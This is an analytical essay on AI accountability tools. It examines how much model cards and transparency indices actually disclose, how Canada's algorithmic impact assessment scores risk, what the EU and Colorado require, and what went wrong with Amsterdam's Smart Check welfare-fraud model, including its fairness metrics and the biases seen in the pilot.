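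Another of Boyd's participants, an engineer, took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already raised the concerns about the data. The engineer still read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have. Correll and colleagues tested this kind of reassurance with their bar-exam model. They showed 83 people, recruited online, the profiles of eight candidates with the model's prediction for each. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information shown was correct, but the researchers left out any measure that would have shown that the model relied on race and sex.

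People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. That group rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups each rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

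These were explanation panels for the general public, and engineers reading a model card might be harder to reassure. But many cards contain this kind of accuracy figure, one that isn't broken down by group. The effect also seems to depend on how well people understand the information. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of charts that explain biased models, found that people who understood the charts better trusted the models less, possibly because they were more likely to see the bias.

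*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed model cards affect how often models are downloaded. An employee of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. The first batch of 26 models did no better than the comparison group, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday, but downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16. Downloads don't show whether anyone read the section on limitations or acted on it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the fact sheets that vendors fill in for American governments, found that there was still little evidence on how people write, interpret and use such documents.

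### How much do developers fill in?

As of October 2022, most developers on Hugging Face had left the model card largely empty or had not used one at all. The site held 74,970 models, and 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people usually downloaded a model with some documentation. Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections.

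| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but most left out its limits and test results, which a cautious user would want first. Those who did report results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered improper ones. These percentages come from a keyword search, which doesn't measure the quality of a section, so they probably overstate how informative the cards are.

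Lack of time is only part of the explanation, since the employee who wrote the 42 new cards needed about 40 minutes for each. Convenience also matters, since about 85% of the environmental sections came from software that builds a model and fills in the carbon figures automatically. Software can report a quantity it can measure, but it would not produce the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from dataset creators. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who tried answering datasheet questions. The practitioners' existing approach to documentation was largely ad hoc and short-sighted.

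The Hugging Face figures are now four years old. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) used data from the same site and year, and also found that few cards covered metrics, caveats or recommendations. More recent studies are much smaller but reach similar conclusions. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) derived 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten model cards. It found that developers focused on their models' capabilities and reliability, and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

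For datasets, *TEDI* (2025) applied 143 factual questions to the documentation of more than 100 collections that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text. Many commonly used collections fell short of minimum ethical standards. Because the answers came from documentation, some makers may have behaved better than their records suggest.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers disclose about general-purpose models (also called foundation models), which often come with system cards. It has 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company could make public, and awards a point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Companies can submit their own reports, and the index's researchers compile reports for some of those that don't.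 The companies can then respond and clarify their practices.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 in the second edition in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

This drop reflects changes in the index as well as in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the indicators, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that they made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, some companies in both editions lost far more than others: Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, but Google by only 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Some disclosures also stopped. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed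 the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. Most reported tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or training on the same material. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of matters such as fairness. A high score on the transparency index is not in itself evidence of good behaviour, because a company can earn points by describing a bad result clearly.

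### What a complete card leaves out

Even a developer who fills in every field of a model card honestly is writing before most users have deployed the model. Suppose a card reports a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% for a fraud detection model, based on 1,000 test cases, half of them fraudulent. The model correctly flagged 450 of the 500 fraudulent cases and wrongly flagged 25 of the 500 honest ones, so about 5% of its flags were wrong. An agency then runs the model on 1,000 claims, of which only 20 are fraudulent. At the same error rates, it flags 18 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so 73% of its flags are wrong. The card would be accurate, but the chance that a flagged claimant is honest would depend on the share of claims that are fraudulent, which only the agency could supply.

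Mitchell and colleagues wrote a model card for a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers the model to websites through its Perspective service. According to the card, the model is meant to support human moderators and is not suitable for fully automated moderation. Each website decides how to use the scores, so a reader of the card can't find out whether a particular site deletes comments automatically anyway.

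The same card contains results for two versions of the toxicity model. Version 1 performed poorly on comments that included words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much more evenly across such terms. A card that covered only version 5 would mislead someone whose comment was processed by version 1. Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release, but a developer has no control over what customers do with the model afterwards. If a customer trains it further on its own data, the result is a different model, and the published results may no longer hold.

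A card also has no results for harms that nobody tested for. The form partly addresses this by having developers list the factors that could matter separately from those they tested. The smile card, for example, lists skin type as a likely source of error and notes that the dataset had no labels for it. But developers can only list factors they have thought of. Some users of Perspective ran into version 1's trouble with words for gay people before there was any card, and the later tests used artificial sentences that cover only a small range of comments.

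Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubt that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards. They propose using cards alongside outside audits, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

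## How does an impact assessment arrive at a level of risk?

An impact assessment, unlike a model card, normally covers one planned use, so it can describe whom the system will affect and what those people could lose. Some assessments present this as an argument in prose, while others produce a score that determines how much oversight the system gets. Selbst groups the existing laws and proposals into three main models: the environmental statement, the data protection assessment and the scored questionnaire.

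### Three models of assessment

Under the environmental model, an agency answers open-ended questions about how it designed a project and which reasonable alternatives it rejected. It then publishes the resulting statement and takes comments. When Selbst was writing, US rules allowed up to 300 pages in extraordinary circumstances, but some statements were much longer, and critics often complained that agencies put quantity of information ahead of quality.

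The data protection model comes from Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must carry out an assessment whenever its handling of personal data is likely to pose a "high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, so it has to judge the risk before it knows whether it must do an assessment. Official guidance interprets "high risk" broadly. Selbst quotes other scholars who think an organisation will often need to do an assessment to show that none was required.

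Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, which Selbst describes as quick and efficient. Most questions are multiple choice, and the answers earn points. Officials write some answers in their own words, but these do not count towards the score.

| | Environmental statement | GDPR assessment | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open-ended, about the design process | A systematic description, a justification and planned safeguards | Mostly multiple choice, with points |
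| Rejected alternatives | The agency must describe them | No explicit duty, though explaining the safeguards may involve some of them | Officials give reasons for automating, but rejected designs are not a listed topic |
| Publication | In full, for public comment | Not compulsory; official guidance recommends a summary | Answers and final score |

Assessment models differ in how they treat rejected alternatives, which is important for anyone who wants to know why a system behaves as it does. Only the environmental model clearly calls for a list of the target variables a team considered, which would have been useful in the hospital case. Selbst considers open-ended questions an important feature of an assessment. The advantage of Canada's method is that a reader can see at once which of two systems the government considers riskier, and can check how it reached that view.

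### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019, and all new systems have had to comply with it since April 2020. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It can also cover systems that only support an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

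The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes live, when they publish the results.

| Topic | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups among the clients |
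| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning the steps the department has taken to reduce the risks. Ten points are for consultation, and the other 67 are for measures such as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy.

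The two totals combine in a simple way. Let R be the risk score and M the mitigation score:

- if M is below 80% of 77, the final score is R;
- if M is 80% of 77 or more, the final score is 0.85 × R.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, which sets what the department must do. The duties below are from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system | Staff training |
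|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system can | Nobody | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system can | Nobody | Written documentation |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A human | The department's top official | Documentation and courses |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A human | The Treasury Board | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |

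The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The four levels remain, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still lists as a condition that a human make the final decision at the top two levels.

Departments must also commission a peer review for systems at Level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At Level IV, they need at least two experts. Reviewers can be academics, government experts or paid contractors. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

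Level I requires much less. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage claims record a risk score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire. This score put the system at Level I, so the department did not have to commission a peer review or notify the people affected.

### How good safeguards can remove other safeguards

Suppose a department plans a system that scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. It has earned 61 mitigation points, just short of the 61.6 it needs for the deduction, so the system is at Level III. The department then adds one more safeguard, worth a single point. Its mitigation score is now above the threshold, and the risk score falls by 15%:

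98 × 0.85 = 83.3

83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3%

The system drops to Level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decisions, its top official to approve the system or its staff to take training courses. The deduction has the same effect on any risk score between 51% and about 58%. It also moves systems that score between 76% and about 88% from Level IV down to Level III, which doesn't require the Treasury Board's approval.

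Some deduction is arguably justified because safeguards should reduce harm, but the safeguards that earn it need not address the risks that raised the score. For example, a department could protect privacy well when the main danger was wrongly refusing people a benefit. It could even reach the threshold for the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points and it needs only 62.

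Once a department has its level, carrying out the duties for that level does not lower it; only a new assessment can. This gives the department a reason to plan its safeguards before it completes the questionnaire, which is presumably what the Treasury Board wants. It also gives the department a reason to keep looking for points when its score is close to a boundary between levels.

### What the number measures

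The score is the system's risk points, after any deduction, as a share of the points available. The Secretariat gives more points to answers that it thinks indicate more risk, but the total is not an estimate of how likely harm is or how many people will suffer it.

If a system scored every available point for its project, its decision and its impact on people, and none for its data, algorithm or technical set-up, it would have 82 points, or 48.5%, and the tool would class its impact as "moderate". A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points in the other sections too, but the answers about its effects on people could not put it at Level III by themselves. The section on data is worth slightly more than the section on impact.

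*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the method behind the points. The Canadian government does not explain how it arrived at them, and some appear contradictory. It is also unclear how the risk and mitigation scores should combine into an overall impact. Some questions cover several rights. For example, officials choose a single rating, from little or no impact to very high impact, for a system's effect on "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy". If a system treated groups unequally but had no effect on privacy, officials would have to give one rating for both.

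Not knowing an answer can also lower the score. The Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has not investigated a danger may get a lower score than one that has looked and found it.

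Departments also score themselves and need to produce evidence only if someone requests it. Some may avoid the questionnaire altogether. Selbst cites a 2021 newspaper report that Canada's privacy commissioner believed the defence department had sidestepped the rules.

### One completed assessment and the people it covered

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared a completed assessment of a Canadian visa-sorting system with what visa applicants wrote online. Canada's immigration department uses the system to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system can find an applicant eligible without an officer's help, but only officers can refuse an application. To keep the system from influencing officers' judgement, the department does not show them the sorting rules or the results of the analysis.

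The assessment put the system at Level II. Officials rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it only sorts applications and makes favourable decisions.

Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about which details of an application the system used, or how the sorting affected what happened next. The department had recorded its bias tests and other checks, but had not published many of these documents.

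The accompanying peer review by Canada's National Research Council was more informative about the technology. It identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and described how the department had trained and tested it. The reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

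The system was easy to explain, but it was still unclear to applicants. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit and looked closely at the roughly 5% about visitor visas. Applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how much money was enough, how long they would wait and whether a visa from another country would help.

One user said the department had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another user was pregnant and wanted help from parents who had already been refused visas, but worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that the official ratings of "moderate" or "little to no" impact do not seem accurate for people in such situations.

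The Reddit posts don't show that the sorting system harmed anyone. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, officers make all the refusals, and some of the delays might have been worse without automation. If the system approves simple applications quickly, other applicants may wait longer, or officers may have more time for them, and a reader can't tell which from the assessment. The study is useful mainly because it identifies waiting as an effect that matters a great deal to applicants and that the assessment barely captures.

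### Assessment duties in the European Union and Colorado

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a different kind of assessment for many of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 27 requires the organisation that uses such a system, rather than its developer, to carry out the assessment. It covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk.

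Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation reports the results to a national regulator and updates the assessment when its answers change. If a GDPR assessment already covers some of this, the organisation can build on it. Article 27 contains no scoring formula and does not require the organisation to describe rejected alternatives. Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the assessment does not determine the level of risk, because the Act has already classed the system as high-risk based on its use.

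The duty to carry out an assessment under Article 27 was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. Monitaur, which sells AI-governance software, tells insurers that they have a "16-month runway", which moves the start to 2 December 2027, counting from the original date. As of December 2026, no organisation has had to carry out an assessment under the article.

Colorado, by contrast, dropped its general assessment duty before it took effect. A law passed in 2024 would have required organisations that used AI in important decisions about people to assess each system every year, recording its purpose, data and performance, analysing the risk of discrimination and explaining how they would monitor the system. Businesses objected to these duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The law was due to take effect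 on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review describes the new law as a framework for transparency, notice and consumer recourse instead of comprehensive risk assessment.

The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) summarises the new duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must tell their customers a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Organisations that use the system must keep records and notify people before using it to make an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the system's role. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a meaningful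 human review.

The implementing rules are less settled. The state's October draft kept the January date, but the attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months after the final rules.

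Unlike an impact assessment, Colorado's new law gives a rejected job applicant an explanation of their own case and a chance to challenge it. But individual explanations are a poor way to find patterns. No applicant could have seen the hiring tool's adverse impact from an explanation of one rejection, however clear.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

All these assessments depend on which effects someone chooses to record. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a measure that institutions construct. This helps explain why an impact is only a stand-in for harm, as Watkins and colleagues warned.

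Impact assessments of algorithms draw on older kinds of assessment. An environmental assessor, for example, might estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, compared with what the river would contain otherwise. Nobody can observe both futures, so the estimate is partly a thought experiment. The people who live nearby may experience the pollution as illness, inedible crops or the loss of a place they enjoyed. To connect the estimate to those harms, the assessor may need a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a doctor who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how it affects children's learning.

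Institutions want measures they can apply in the same way everywhere, but harm depends on a person's circumstances. One applicant refused a visa may miss a holiday, while another may lose a parent's help with a new baby. Metcalf and colleagues warn that organisations may choose measures that suit their own procedures and then meet every formal requirement while overlooking serious harm. The danger is greater when an organisation also judges its own assessment, as with many privacy assessments by US government agencies.

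Metcalf and colleagues largely accept that people must agree on a standard before anyone can be held to it. They think a measure can be constructed and still be real, and that agreed categories of impact give the parties something to act on. For example, a wildlife biologist and a soil scientist may understand an environmental impact differently, but the shared term lets them work on the same assessment.

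There is nothing special about the 51% boundary between Canada's Levels II and III, but a department whose system scores 60% after any deduction can't argue that its impact is too uncertain to require a human decision. A fixed set of answers also gives critics a definite claim to dispute. Das and colleagues could challenge the rating "little to no impact" because the immigration department had to choose one and publish it. Officials writing a long narrative could have avoided such a clear commitment.

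This is a good argument for having some measure, but it does not show that a particular one is adequate. Metcalf and colleagues want several kinds of experts and the people a system affects to help decide what to measure. They also want whoever chooses the measures to justify them and keep checking them against actual harm.

Canada does at least revise its tool, which its managers call a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has expanded it from 51 risk questions worth 126 points in an earlier version to 65 worth 169 today. The 2023 revision added questions about effects on people with disabilities, and the 2025 revision added more detailed questions about impacts in general. A question about how long each group of applicants waits would be a small addition, and the immigration department presumably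 has the figures already.

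## What did Amsterdam learn from assessing its welfare-fraud model in full?

Amsterdam spent four years on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wrote down what it expected the model to do, tried it on real applicants and let journalists analyse the outcome. Outsiders could therefore compare the forecast with results, whereas they had few results to compare with the forecast that Canada's immigration department published for its visa-sorting system.

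The journalists came from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, gives the project's history. Data protection law barred the city from releasing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. The city also couldn't reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, though the differences were too small to change the findings.

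Investigations like this are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found limited evidence on how governments' AI systems behave once staff use them.

### A replacement for the first screening

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, and the investigation may delay the applicant's money.

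Officials hoped a model would choose which applications to investigate better than caseworkers did, leading to fewer investigations and a larger share ending in rejection. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid must repay the money. The city thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

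Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. The city had also once used a scorecard that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in the city's *Researchworthiness*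 entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

### What is a wrongful application?

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned this from 3,400 past investigations, with labels that reflected the judgment of the people who had carried them out. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group's applications more often.

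The label "investigation-worthy" also leaves open whether a person who makes a mistake on a form has done something wrong. Dutch social security law treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city government promised to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and accidental errors. The label can cover both, so a model trained on it isn't trained to separate them.

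The sample was also unrepresentative. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. The training data left out people who had never been suspected, even though they made up most of those the model would score.

### Recipients' representatives object

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Officials also completed a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment. Of the bodies consulted, only the Participation Council refused to approve the project. The council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare.

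Officials presented the model to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised them to stop in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected to treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. It also thought processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued working on the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal.

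Officials and the council also meant different things by "proportionate". In the register entry, officials argued that Smart Check was proportionate because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations than caseworkers did. The council compared it with a welfare office that did not profile applicants. A bias test cannot settle that disagreement, because even an unbiased model would score every applicant as a possible suspect.

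Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, shared the council's view. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. But Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, including that the system does not use protected characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now and legislators to ban them, the journalist van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*. SyRI, a national tool for detecting welfare fraud, was stopped after a court in The Hague found it unlawful on human rights grounds in 2020.

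Amsterdam's elected council members did not hear of Smart Check until March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, later said that questions such as when profiling is justified are "something you cannot put into a checkbox."

### Four ways to count false accusations

To test for bias, officials had to define equal treatment, and researchers have proposed dozens of definitions. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model. In the table, "innocent" applicants are those whose applications city staff judged not to need investigating.

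| Measure | What it counts | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Innocent people flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged, out of all innocent people in the group | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Innocent people flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

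The model appears harsher on people without Dutch nationality by three of the measures, but harsher on Dutch nationals by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch national was more likely to be a mistake.

Measures like these can conflict whenever one group contains a larger share of true cases than another. Suppose a model works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people by two sensible standards: 60% of the people it flags are true cases, and it catches 60% of all true cases. True cases make up 30% of group A and 20% of group B.

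| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 200 |
| True cases caught | 300 × 0.6 = 180 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 | 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 300 − 180 = 120 | 200 − 120 = 80 |
| All innocent people | 700 | 800 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 120 ÷ 700 = 17.1% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

An innocent person in group A runs a much higher risk of investigation, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The general rule is short. If p is the share of true cases in a group, c the share of them that the model catches, and r the share of its flags that are right, then:

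false positive rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

If c and r are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model catches nobody or never flags an innocent person. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% by flagging fewer people in that group. If 60% of its flags there were still correct, the model would flag 175 people and catch 105 of the 300 true cases, or 35%. In group B, it would still catch 60% of true cases.

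The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it describes any reduction in one kind of bias as certain to increase another.

Amsterdam's figures fit the same pattern. Among Dutch nationals, wrongly flagged people made up 13.7% of the group and 25.9% of its innocent members, so about 53% of the group was innocent and 47% were true cases. The same calculation for non-Dutch nationals gives about 40% innocent and 60% true cases. But these shares depend on staff judgements. If staff were too ready to suspect foreigners, some of the "true cases" were false accusations that none of the four measures could detect.

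Officials decided to equalise the false positive share so that each group as a whole would bear the same burden of needless investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it had more to do with the model's efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. Their choice is defensible, but it does not protect innocent individuals equally. Had officials lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7% and changed nothing else, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. Like other measures of impact, the false positive share also only approximates harm, and it counts a request for bank statements the same as a surprise visit.

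### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

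Officials also tested their caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, so relying on them instead of the model would not have avoided bias.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that had merited investigation less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. Smart Check had no information about nationality, but it could pick up patterns correlated with it, and the new weights made those patterns weaker signs that a case merited investigation.

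The correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The model was fairer by the measure and for the groups that officials had chosen. Officials had not tried to correct the bias against men. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. Officials did not notice the effect on parents because their bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

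De Zwart also warned that a model can treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women. Officials could test women with a migration background separately, but they might then miss unfairness to those in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group to test.

### What happened in the pilot

In the summer of 2023, Smart Check began scoring new applications in a pilot, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. It processed nearly 1,600 applications. The corrected model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

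Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's account is more favourable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' finding of more investigations. The journalists also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with no current human results for comparison.

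The disagreement about bias matters less than it seems to, because Groot Wassink had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, so an inconclusive result was enough to end the project. The requirement was another ethical choice, about who should bear the burden of proof, and the city did not apply it to its caseworkers.

### Why the test was a poor forecast

Part of the explanation is that more than half of the training cases merited investigation, a larger share than among real applicants. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the 0.56 cut-off was too low for the pilot, which would explain the extra investigations. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

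Nobody has established why the biases reversed. The correction may have gone too far. The data scientists set the weights to cancel a bias they saw in older cases, and if that bias was weaker among the new applicants, the same weights would have pushed the model against Dutch nationals. But this doesn't easily explain the bias against women, since the team had not adjusted for gender. Staff may also have judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences.

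Chance could also explain the gap, because dividing 1,600 applications into groups leaves fewer in each to compare. For example, half the applications might have come from women, with the model wrongly flagging 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. We therefore can't tell from the percentage gap alone whether the model had a lasting bias against women.

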